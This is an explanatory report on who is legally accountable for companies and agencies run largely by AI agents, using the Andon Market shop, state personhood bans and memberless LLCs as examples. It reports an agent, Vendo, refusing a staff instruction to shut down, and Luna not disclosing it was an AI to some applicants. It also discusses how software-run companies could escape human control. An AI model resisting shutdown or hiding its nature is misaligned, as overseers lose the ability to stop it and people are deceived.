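# Legal accountability of companies and public agencies run largely by AI

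## What it means for an organization to answer to people

An AI agent named Luna manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, and Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Since the shop opened in April 2026, Luna has chosen the stock, set the prices, dealt with suppliers and hired the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described Luna as effectively the chief executive.

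The shop is an early and very small example of an AI-run organization, meaning a company or public body in which AI systems make most operating decisions without a person approving each one. Lawmakers are now deciding which human, if any, must answer for such a body when something goes wrong. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a draft bill that would allow an AI agent to be a company's legally recognized manager, and Argentina also has a bill. Other laws, by contrast, reserve company board seats for humans.

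### Who stands behind the shop

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, set the shop up. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), and handed Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. "We did have to sign the lease," its co-founder Lukas Petersson told USA Today, in an interview that Moneywise quotes. Andon Labs also employs the staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that they have guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and quotes the company's launch post: "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." (The post adds: "For now.")

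Luna is software and cannot legally own anything, although the Andon Market website gives Luna's title as Owner and includes a passage in Luna's name that reads "I own this store." A landlord owed rent would sue Andon Labs, which signed the lease, and a worker owed wages would sue Andon Labs as the employer. An injured customer would very probably sue the same company, or a subsidiary if one formally runs the shop.

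Blaming Luna would probably not help. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian ruling in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That ruling does not bind a Californian court, but such a court seems unlikely to view the argument more favorably.

The arrangement had its first serious test in August 2026, when a worker lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. Months earlier, Luna had written an attendance policy that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. But the policy was no longer in Luna's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Andon Labs told Luna to search for its own rules and then consider whether the worker was the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal. People at the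 lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

Andon Labs' blog post called the firing "Luna's decision" but admitted that "we had to remind her to act". In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, Barmann (2026) thought the humans had led Luna to it. The dispute hardly matters for employment law, because only the employer can end the contract and Luna is not the employer.

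### Persons, companies and the people who run them

The law distinguishes persons, who can have rights and duties, from things, which cannot. A natural person is a human being. A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and that includes companies. Nobody thinks companies are conscious. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) points out that they have legal personhood because it is useful, which is why some scholars think AI systems could have it too. Luna is currently a thing under the law, so when it appears to buy something, the buyer is a company.

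Most companies also have limited liability, which means that owners can lose only what they put in, not their other assets. Suppose a separate company ran the shop, had only the $60,000 that Luna had left by September 2026, and owed the full three years' rent of $270,000. The landlord could take the $60,000 but would lose the remaining $210,000, however rich the owners were, unless they had guaranteed the lease or a court held them liable for the company's debts, which courts seldom do. Limited liability encourages people to invest in ventures they can't watch closely, but it also means that a company with little money can do far more damage than it can pay for.

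A corporation's shareholders own it and elect the directors, who sit on the board that governs it. Its officers are the executives who run it day to day. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a more flexible US form whose owners settle most management questions in a private operating agreement. Luna holds no legal office, regardless of what the press calls it. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, describes the agent taking broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". This seems to mean people at Andon Labs, whether or not any of them is a director.

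"Agent" is a confusing word here because it already has a legal meaning. In law, an agent is a person who has authority to act for someone else, the principal, and whose acts within that authority bind the principal. An employee who orders candles for a shop is an agent in this sense. An AI agent that orders them is closer to a tool, but the company using it generally still has to pay for the candles.

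Directors and officers owe the company two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Drawing on Australian, British and Delaware law, Blycha and colleagues argue that directors must also maintain systems that report serious risks to the board, and so ought to know about harm from AI agents that staff use without permission.

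Directors owe both duties to the company, though, and usually not to outsiders. A customer cheated by the shop can sue the company, but normally cannot sue a director merely for paying too little attention. If one person is the sole owner and sole director, nobody inside the company has much reason to enforce either duty.

### What accountability needs

An organization answers to people when five things are in place:

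1. Someone identifiable, whom a victim or a regulator can name and find.
2. A duty which that someone owes.
3. Information about what the organization did, and why.
4. A body, usually a court or regulator, with the power to judge.
5. A sanction that changes behavior.

Suppose a future worker at the shop believes that Luna recommended her dismissal because she was pregnant. She can identify her employer, Andon Labs. US employment law forbids dismissing her for that reason, whether a person or an AI recommends it. A court can hear the case and award her money.

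She will have trouble getting the evidence, which is in Luna's records. The lab holds those records, and she would need a court's help to get them. Rejected applicants would be even worse off, because some may never learn that software turned them down. The Next Web reports that Luna interviewed people by phone and did not always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked.

The five depend on one another. Perfect records are of little use against a company that nobody can find, and a clear duty has little effect if breaking it carries no penalty. Legislators designed most sanctions for humans, so sanctions need a closer look.

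| Sanction | What it acts on | What happens when software makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | The company's money, which goes to the victim | The victim gets paid if the company has assets or insurance; the software has nothing of its own to lose |
| Fines | The company's money, which goes to the state | The company pays up to the same limit; the software changes only if someone changes it, or if it takes the loss into account |
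| Dissolution | The company's legal existence | The company ends, but another company can run a copy of the software |
| Disqualification | A human's right to serve as a director or officer | No effect on software, which holds no office |
| Prison | A human's liberty | No effect on software, or on the company as such |

Prison and disqualification cannot affect software, but damages and fines can affect it indirectly. An agent instructed to make a profit, as Luna is, might change its behavior in response to a fine, provided it keeps the fine in its memory, which Luna failed to do with its own staff handbook. Fines work more dependably through people, because they cost the owners money and the owners then get the software fixed.

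Software cannot fear a penalty, which is the main reason to look for an accountable human, an identified person whom the law holds answerable for what an organization does. Such a person can fear being penalized for what the software does, but that fear is useful only if they can influence what it does.

### Control on paper and in practice

Formal authority is the legal right to decide, such as a director's vote or an employer's power to dismiss. Effective control is the practical ability to understand, overrule, stop or replace whatever makes an organization's decisions. The same person often has both, so they are easy to confuse. Telling them apart requires asking who can understand, overrule, stop or replace the decision-maker, and what the consequences would be, because a power that would ruin the company if used will mostly go unused.

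Andon Labs holds all the formal authority at Andon Market. As for understanding, its founders told Observer that they monitor every interaction and analyze the traces, the records of what the agent did. This takes a lot of work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which concerns its vending machines, says the company could still check almost every customer interaction by hand, but that reading all of the models' output that way was "unsustainable". It used other AI models to help monitor them. Outsiders understand much less. Press accounts of the August dismissal do not even agree on which model was behind it. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, and The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6.

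The lab can overrule Luna but seems to do so selectively. Moneywise reports that the lab's operations team approves significant purchases, and Petersson has said the lab would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. Smaller matters go through unchecked. Luna wrote on Andon Market's blog that it ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the staff schedule without prior human approval.

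*A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an SFGate reporter's complaint that Luna, the AI running the store, still needs people to "rubber stamp" its decisions. The reporter was criticizing Luna's lack of independence, but the phrase also raises doubts about human oversight, since a rubber stamp is an approval that changes nothing. Assessing that oversight requires knowing how often the lab has rejected Luna's decisions.

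The clerks also overrule Luna informally. One told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. A worker described his supervisor to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity". So Luna may control less than its publicity suggests, and people with no formal authority over it have some of that control instead.

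The lab can switch Luna off, but doing so also stops the shop from operating. The Next Web reported that two visitors in June could not buy anything because Luna was offline and no one had authorized the employee on duty to take their money. Unlike a shop with few customers, a hospital or a payments company could not tolerate that interruption, so whoever had the right to switch off its AI would hesitate to do so.

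At a demonstration for Fortune, Lichtenberg writes, a staff member told another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to shut down and hand control to a human, and it refused. Vendo also refused an order backed by a forged letter. Some refusals are useful, because an agent that shut down for any stranger would be easy to sabotage. Vendo's refusal to shut down matters less than whether someone with proper authority has a switch that works without the agent's consent.

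The manager's underlying AI model, at least, looks easy to replace. Andon Labs replayed the lateness case with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant, The Star reports. If the lab switched to another of the most advanced models, the new manager might therefore behave much like the old one.

Andon Labs does fairly well on all four questions, which makes the shop an easy case. The lab's business is watching agents, and it can afford to lose money on a shop to do so. Its customers may be less well placed. In September 2026 the company announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business over to AI agents with access to email, phone and banking. According to Slashdot, it is a research preview with a waiting list. An owner who uses Pion will have the same formal authority over the business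 as Andon Labs has over the shop. But that owner may have no time to read traces, and after a couple of years may employ nobody who remembers how to do the work without the agents. The owner would then have gradually lost control of the business, even though the legal paperwork had not changed.

### From a missing person to an empty title

Philosophers have worried about a similar problem for two decades. Brensing takes the term "responsibility gap" from Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007). A responsibility gap arises when an AI system does something with serious moral or legal consequences and no person can clearly be held responsible. The developers did not choose the act, the operator did not foresee it, and the system itself cannot bear the blame.

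The difficulty of holding a company legally liable for what its AI agents do is easy to overstate. Blycha and colleagues argue that liability depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not on whether the exact way it came about was. Published incidents have shown that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so a company that deploys one can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen this. Where doubt remains, a legislature can settle it with a short provision that requires the owner to pay or makes a named officer responsible.

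Brensing, who works on an AGI rights project, accepts that holding developers, operators or owners responsible works as long as humans have real control, even if it is indirect. Once they no longer do, Brensing argues, their responsibility becomes a formality, "detached from actual decision-making authority". Brensing concludes that AI systems should act through their own companies, held within human-controlled holding companies. One can accept this account of the problem and still reject the remedy.

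An AI-run organization could have a director who has a clean record and signs every report but cannot explain, reverse or halt anything the organization does. Company law calls such a person a nominee, someone who holds an office or shares on paper while someone else decides. In an AI-run organization, software or the firm that supplies it may make the decisions. The organization would then be in nominal compliance, meeting the wording of an accountability rule while the person or procedure it names controls nothing. Whether legal rules can keep AI-run organizations answerable to people, or will mostly produce nominal compliance, depends on whether they ensure that the named person or procedure has effective control.

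## Rules that reserve offices for people and deny AI legal personhood

The most direct way to ensure that a human answers for a company is to reserve its offices for humans. Legislatures required human directors on company boards long before anyone proposed appointing software. Since 2022, four US states have also passed exclusion laws, which declare that AI cannot be a legal person. Some bills would also bar AI from listed roles such as company director, but none has become law.

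A human-only office rule decides who may hold a particular post, while a personhood rule decides who can have legal rights and duties at all. People often confuse the two. A company is a legal person but cannot sit on a Delaware board, so AI systems still couldn't be directors there if Delaware made them legal persons. Denying AI systems personhood also doesn't stop them from running a business. Luna runs a shop even though the law treats it as a thing.

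### Who may sit on a board

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", so a single human is enough. This requirement applies only to directors. Section 142 lets a corporation's bylaws or board decide which officers it has, and does not say that they must be natural persons. Its wording does imply that an officer is a "person" of some kind, so an AI chief executive would probably have no standing as an officer, though there is some room for argument.

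Most other states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that the American Bar Association maintains. Montana's version, the *Montana Business Corporation Act* (Montana Code Annotated, 2023), requires a board of "one or more individuals", which again means humans.

Britain's rules are looser. Before 2006, Britain did not restrict companies from serving as directors of other companies (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017). Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* then required at least one director to be a natural person. According to the official notes, any legal person, including another company, may fill the remaining seats. A British company could therefore appoint a second company to its board, and software could run that second company. Both companies would need a human director, but the same person could serve on both boards.

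Parliament voted in 2015 to require all directors to be human, with exceptions, but ministers have never brought the main rule into force. *The Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations* (2024) brought into force only the power to make exceptions. Corporate directors therefore remain lawful, as the law firm Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning company directors* confirms. Companies House, the UK company registrar, sets out the current plan in its *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* timetable, updated in August 2026. Only UK entities could be corporate directors, and their own boards would have to be entirely human, with every member's identity verified. The timetable gives no date for this change. The change would make it harder to hide behind long chains of companies, but software could still make the decisions beneath each human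 board.

### AI directors that were never directors

Companies have been announcing AI board members for more than a decade. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had given a board seat and a vote to VITAL, a program that analyzed life-science companies. Hong Kong lets most private companies have corporate directors if at least one director is human, but VITAL was neither a human nor a company. Legally, it was at most an observer whose "vote" the human directors chose to count. They reportedly agreed to make only investments that VITAL's analysis supported. If so, VITAL could in practice block an investment even though it had no legal status.

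Companies later claimed varying degrees of authority for AI systems. In 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese games company, named Tang Yu, a "virtual humanoid", as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company was more careful in 2024, introducing Aiden Insight as a board observer without a vote. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI called SKAI had become a voting member of its board.

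Where company law does not allow software to be a director, a company cannot make it one by announcing the appointment in a press release. The AI's vote on a board resolution affects the result only if the human directors do not have a majority without it. In that case, the resolution may be invalid, and anyone who opposes it has grounds to challenge it.

These announcements have still had some political effect. In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors of the state's exclusion law cited robot chief executives as one reason for it.

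### The four exclusion laws

Idaho passed the first exclusion law in 2022. It says that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood", as reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*. A second sentence preserves the status of corporations and other entities that Idaho recognized before July 1, 2022. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes AI as almost an afterthought in the early debate, which was mainly about environmentalism and animal rights, particularly whether rivers and forests could sue.

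North Dakota's ban came next, becoming law in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023). It removes AI from the state's general definition of a person. Utah's 2024 law instead forbids government bodies to recognize AI as a legal person. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reads the Idaho and Utah statutes as binding courts, agencies and lawmakers. A state legislature can still repeal its own statute, so in practice the limit on lawmakers must apply mainly to local ones. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. The case was pending when Tony Rost described it in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*.

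A Tennessee law from April 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware "or any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the Tennessee Code. Corporations remain persons, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex. FastDemocracy, another tracker, lists votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2 in favor of the bill.

All four rules have little immediate effect, because AI systems already lacked legal personhood. AI Frontiers argues that the rules mainly prevent judges from recognizing it in the future. None of the four lists company offices that AI may not hold, and AI Frontiers notes that they leave open whether non-persons may run a corporation.

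Statutes that deny AI legal personhood could also indirectly bar AI from some offices. Where a state's company law requires a manager to be a "person", a statute that excludes AI from the meaning of that word also prevents it from serving as a manager. The effect depends on each company statute, since many have their own definitions.

### What Ohio and Missouri would add

Ohio's House Bill 469 and Missouri's House Bill 1769 go much further and mention company offices. The text of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* closely matches the official summary of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, probably not by coincidence. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarizes a study of all the exclusion bills, reports that many of them share nearly identical text and that there is ample evidence of coordination across state lines.

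Both bills declare AI "nonsentient" and bar it from marrying. The clauses that matter for an AI-run organization are these:

| Subject | Rule in both bills | How an AI-run company could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | An AI cannot be an officer, director, manager or anything similar; any appointment is void | Appoint a human, and have the software advise |
| Property | An AI cannot own anything; its assets belong to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it | Keep everything in the company's name |
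| Harm | The AI's owner or user is responsible, even for misuse; a developer is liable for defects | Make a company with few assets the owner |
| Oversight | Owners must supervise any AI that could affect welfare, property or public safety; failure may count as negligence | Adopt a supervision policy and name a supervisor |
| Blame | An AI cannot bear liability, and calling it "aligned" excuses nobody | Nothing needs to change |
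| Serious incidents | Owners and developers must notify the authorities and cooperate with investigations | File the notice |

The sponsors present these bills as putting responsibility on humans. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (News From The States, *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). But the bill places responsibility on the "owner" or user, and an owner can be a corporation. The summary of Missouri's bill likewise refers to "human actors or entities". A company with one human director and no money would qualify as an owner under either bill.

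Ohio also defines an owner very broadly, to include anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. At a shop like Andon Market, that would plainly cover Andon Labs. It might also cover Anthropic, which created the underlying model, although another clause makes developers liable only for negligence or defects. A court would have to decide which clause prevails. The property clause is similarly unclear, because it gives the AI's assets to "the person responsible" for development, deployment or operation, which may be handled by three different companies.

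Both bills do anticipate the empty bank account. Courts can sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Missouri's bill would let a court reach parent companies and "key stakeholders" in three situations:

- someone intentionally gave an AI subsidiary too little money, in order to avoid paying damages;
- someone used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability;
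- the parent directly controlled the AI or its risk decisions while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

Ohio's bill lists the same three situations but reverses the rule, so parents and stakeholders have no liability under this doctrine for violations of the bill unless the claimant proves one of them. All three depend largely on bad purpose. Suppose the owners of an AI-run shop put in $100,000, honestly thinking it would be enough, and the shop then injured a customer whose claim was worth $1 million. The customer could take what was left of the $100,000 but would struggle to get anything from the owners. Another clause forbids using corporate liability protections to "evade responsibility" for direct harm from AI. That might help the customer, but it is hard to reconcile with the clause before it. The Ohio Legislature's fiscal note predicts only that the bill may clarify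 liability "to some extent".

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill has passed, and neither looks likely to. Ohio's House technology committee held three hearings on HB 469 in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio Legislature, and the bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. The legislature's two-year session ends in late December. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that lawmakers would probably miss that deadline for AI rules generally. If HB 469 doesn't pass by then, it lapses and a legislator would have to reintroduce it.

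A Missouri Senate committee heard a companion measure, Senate Bill 859, according to *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*. The regular session ended in May. In September, AI Frontiers counted four states with enacted laws, and Missouri was not one of them.

Oklahoma came closest when its House passed Representative Cody Maynard's House Bill 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Maynard told reporters he would look at reintroducing some of his ideas in new versions, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). President Trump has discouraged states from regulating AI, but Maynard does not think the bill conflicted with that policy, because it did not regulate how businesses use AI.

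James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that Kentucky state Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, was preparing to introduce a bill confirming that AI is not a person. The bill would also stop people from escaping criminal responsibility because they used AI to commit the crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). Kentucky's next regular legislative session begins in January 2027.

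Similar bills in Washington, South Carolina and Wisconsin had not become law by September, and their legislative sessions are over. Pennsylvania's session ended on November 30, so any bill still pending there has lapsed too. It therefore seems that still only four such laws have been enacted, and more bills are likely in 2027.

### What the rules catch

A Delaware corporation with one human director who approves every proposal from its AI system satisfies section 141(b). Section 141(a) requires that the business be managed "by or under the direction of" the board, and the director's approvals meet that requirement, at least formally. Under section 141(f), the director can consent in writing or electronically instead of holding a meeting, and can have the consent take effect when a chosen event occurs, up to 60 days later. The director might therefore sign several consents at the start of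 each month, each to take effect when the AI reports a certain result.

Section 141(e) makes this slightly riskier for the director. It protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees, board committees and carefully selected outside experts. An AI system is not obviously any of these, so a director who relies on its raw output may lack the protection they would have if an accountant gave the same advice. The company can probably avoid this problem by having a human officer review and present the output. Even without that protection, someone entitled to sue, usually the company or a shareholder, would still have to prove that the director breached a duty, which is unlikely to happen where the director is also the sole owner.

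The exclusion laws do not apply to this corporation. It is a legal person, so it owns the property, signs the contracts and appears in court, and the AI does not need to do so in its own name. Much the same is true of the zero-member LLC, which is left with no owners and has an operating agreement that requires it to follow the decisions of software. The legal person would be the LLC, not the software.

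Ohio's bill would forbid an AI to "serve as" a manager as well as to be appointed as one, and a court could read those words to cover software that runs a company without any title. But the only stated consequence is that the appointment is void, and software without a title was never appointed. The clause has no fine, and it doesn't identify anyone who commits an offense by breaking it. Companies that announced an AI chief executive would have to drop the title but could leave the software running as before.

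The shadow director, a concept in British law, looks better suited to the problem. This is someone outside the board whose instructions the directors usually follow, and who can owe duties as a result. Software cannot be a shadow director because it is not a person. The firm that supplies or configures it conceivably could be, if the software's settings amounted to instructions to the board, but that would stretch the concept far beyond its normal use.

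Rules that require directors to be human reliably let a victim, regulator or prosecutor find at least one person connected with the company. That person can lose the right to be a director or, for some offenses, go to prison, but the rules do not give them effective control of the AI.

### The case for the bans

Supporters of these laws mostly appeal to human responsibility. Maynard says in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026) that AI should "assist humans, not replace human responsibility". In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, he compares AI to a hammer, which has no rights either. Terjesen and Ryall argue in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (2026) that the laws are necessary on grounds of philosophy, law and common sense.

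Denying AI legal personhood guards against companies using AI agents to shield themselves from debts. A company can already do this with a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person and often has little money. If courts treated AI agents as persons too, a company might let an agent sign contracts in the agent's own name, leaving victims to sue an agent with no money.

Critics reply that no such shield exists today. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out that the law can already hold several parties responsible for harm from AI, and argues that a blanket ban on AI liability does not clarify corporate accountability. In the Air Canada case, a Canadian tribunal needed no exclusion law to reject the airline's attempt to blame its chatbot, and California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The critics seem right about current law, but the bans protect against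 a future court ruling. They do not close the existing loophole of using an ordinary subsidiary with too little money to pay damages.

Another argument for the bans is that they would limit AI's power. AI Frontiers opposes the bans but accepts that an AI with rights to own property and control companies could accumulate wealth and influence at everyone else's expense. It adds that a company could copy its agents to create huge numbers of digital persons, which would be alarming if they could vote. The bans would block these legal routes to power. But an AI that runs an ordinary company can already build up wealth in the company's name, so anyone worried mainly about AI's power should want limits on what AI-run companies may do, whatever the AI's legal status.

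### The case against them

The most common objection is that the bans are premature. Rost complains that none has a sunset clause, under which it would expire unless lawmakers renewed it, and that none distinguishes current systems from future ones. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. AI Frontiers similarly warns against decisions that are hard to undo.

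Rost overstates the case by writing that every such law closes the question "permanently", since a later legislature can repeal these statutes with an ordinary vote. Still, repeal takes time and political effort, and until it happens judges cannot adapt the law case by case as they otherwise might. Rost proposes a ten-year sunset. Supporters would give up very little, since the ban would apply in full until then.

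The declarations about sentience are harder to defend. Claggett bases the Ohio bill on the belief that only humans bear God's image, and critics answer that a legislature cannot settle whether a machine is conscious. Lawmakers could delete every reference to sentience and keep the liability rules, because accountability does not depend on this dispute. Companies are legal persons without being conscious, so a finding that AI is not conscious would be no reason to deny it a similar status. Even if AI were found to be conscious, that would not settle who should pay for the damage it does.

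Some scholars think legal personhood could make AI more accountable. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers summarizes, argue that advanced AI systems should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts, because the law could then hold them to account. An AI with goals of its own would need money and computing power to pursue them, and might obey the law to avoid losing those resources. AI Frontiers acknowledges that much more work is needed to show that real systems would respond this way. The A-corp, a proposed company owned by identified humans and run by AIs, would try the same approach without making the AI itself a legal person, because the company would hold the assets at risk.

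Less has been written on whether barring AI from boards in particular is a mistake. The nearest argument concerns firms. Oxford Law Blogs describes a proposal, developed with Todd Henderson of the University of Chicago, for "Board Service Providers", companies that would serve as a director or, preferably, as the whole board. On this view, rules that only humans can be directors prevent a useful experiment. The same argument could apply to software, which can read every document the company produces and attend every meeting.

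The analogy is weak on accountability, which matters most here. A service company has assets, a reputation and staff, so shareholders can sue it if it does the job badly. Software has none of these unless a firm provides them, and then the firm might as well be the director. Companies also lose little under the rule that directors must be human, because an AI system can give the board the same analysis without a vote. But if an adviser without a vote can do nearly everything a director can, the rule doesn't protect the public much either. It is worth having because it identifies a human, provided that other rules give that person a reason to pay attention and the power to act. It also applies only to corporations, and a Delaware LLC does not need a board.

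## How a company can lawfully operate with no human in charge

A Delaware LLC can have another company as its manager and another as its owner, so the chain of owners and managers might never lead to a human. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined such a case in 1986, and *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells it. His Personless Corporation made widgets, bought back all its own shares, dismissed its staff and handed management to computers. Dan-Cohen thought its legal position would hardly change. It could still enforce its contracts and would still have to perform them.

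Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way to set up a company with no human in charge. His paper *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) describes an LLC with no members, the legal term for an LLC's owners. If the method works, a rule that holds a human inside the company accountable would have no one to apply to.

### Bayern's four steps

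The method works because LLC law leaves so much to the operating agreement. Bayern (2021) argues that modern statutes in effect let a contract act as a legal entity, and that a contract can make a company's actions depend on anything people can check, including a program's output. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out four steps. The wording below comes from the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a template that many states have adopted.

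| Step | Statutory wording | How secure it is |
|---|---|---|
| A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member | "One or more persons" may form one | Settled |
| The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as software decides | The agreement governs "the activities of the company and the conduct of those activities" | Apparently untested for so broad a handover |
| The founder transfers the software and equipment to the LLC | Members may contribute "property" | Settled |
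| The founder withdraws, and the LLC continues | A member may leave "at any time", but the LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members" | Disputed, and apparently untested |

The software can be simple. Bayern's early example was a program that runs vending machines and pays people to stock them. A company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, so the program would need a way to hire a lawyer unless the founder put one on retainer before leaving. The LLC would still have to obey the law, and the state could dissolve it for failing to file reports or pay fees.

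### Would a court accept it?

*Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) argues that an operating agreement can change the 90-day rule, which appears to block the last step. The uniform act lists the rules an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list, so a founder could replace 90 days with 90 years. Bayern also notes that New York's statute has a similar rule but allows 180 days.

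That is a strong argument on the text, but the uniform act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, "including a sole member". After the founder leaves, the company has no members, so a court might well ask whose agreement is keeping it in existence.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer similarly argues that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless", because New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Scherer also argues that the statutes are written for companies run by members or managers, and that courts would reject Bayern's reading as absurd.

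Bayern replies that definitions should not override a statute's working provisions, and that New York's own dissolution section allows for a period without members. Virginia's statute goes further by letting people form an LLC before it has any members and setting no default deadline for finding some. Legislators intended this for "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. A memberless LLC is therefore conceivable, although nobody drafted these provisions for a company that would stay memberless forever.

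In discussing whether such an arrangement is absurd, Bayern imagines that an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors learn that a robot runs the LLC and sue. Bayern asks what undoing the sale would achieve and what legal wrong the neighbors have suffered. But a court could treat the purchase as valid and still order the LLC to sell the house, pay its debts and close.

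Bayern also points out that a dissolved LLC continues to exist while it winds up its affairs, possibly for years. This is of limited help, because under the uniform act the company then exists only for that purpose, and the last member's legal representative may take charge of the winding up, which would put a human back in control.

### Companies that own each other

Bayern proposes a fallback that avoids the 90-day rule. The founder forms two LLCs, gives each an operating agreement that defers to the software, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each LLC now has one member, as the statutes require. Corporate law limits such circular ownership by stopping a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, but LLC statutes usually have no such rule.

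LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls Bayern's claims about memberless LLCs questionable but thinks the pair would probably be possible in nearly every US state. No court appears to have ruled on such a pair created to put software in control.

Humans can also remain as members without control. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, each paid a small sum to join, whose operating agreement cannot change unless 990 of them agree. The founder pays 20 of them to promise to vote no on everything. An LLC with four friends as members and a rule requiring unanimity would work nearly as well. Keeping human members without control seems more likely than leaving an LLC empty, because the company could give a full list of human owners to any official who asked. It would nominally comply with a rule that every company must have human members.

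LoPucki tried something similar with a corporation. Delaware requires directors to be human, but its statute provides for management by a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the company's founding certificate. LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it had no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the filing and, later, an annual report that named no director. In August 2017 it still listed the company as in good standing. A filing office's acceptance is weak evidence of what a judge would decide.

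### Why governments might tolerate such companies

LoPucki thinks that companies controlled by software alone would be dangerous and that governments would struggle to ban them. States and small countries sell company registrations, which provided 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004. A founder can form a company in one place and do business almost anywhere else, so if a state adds restrictions, the founders it meant to restrict register elsewhere and the state loses their fees. Bayern says that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked zero-member LLCs. LoPucki replies that one state's amendment would have little effect.

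An existing company could also move to another jurisdiction by selling its assets to a new company there and dissolving, or by merging into a company there. Many places let a foreign company convert directly into a local one. Delaware and Nevada allow a foreign company to exist under two legal systems at once, so it can drop whichever becomes unfavorable. LoPucki checked eight foreign jurisdictions and found that all but China and Japan let companies move in and out by at least one route.

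Those jurisdictions were stricter than American states in another way, because six of the eight required a human somewhere in the structure, though often one with little to do. An Indian limited liability partnership owned entirely by companies must designate two people, but their listed duties are to file documents and bear penalties. The Cayman Islands required no human for an LLC and did not collect owners' names.

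Events since 2018 partly support LoPucki's account of this competition. LoPucki thought a federal bill requiring companies to disclose their owners was unlikely to pass, citing an estimate of 1 percent for an earlier version. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which left most of them as anonymous to the federal government as before.

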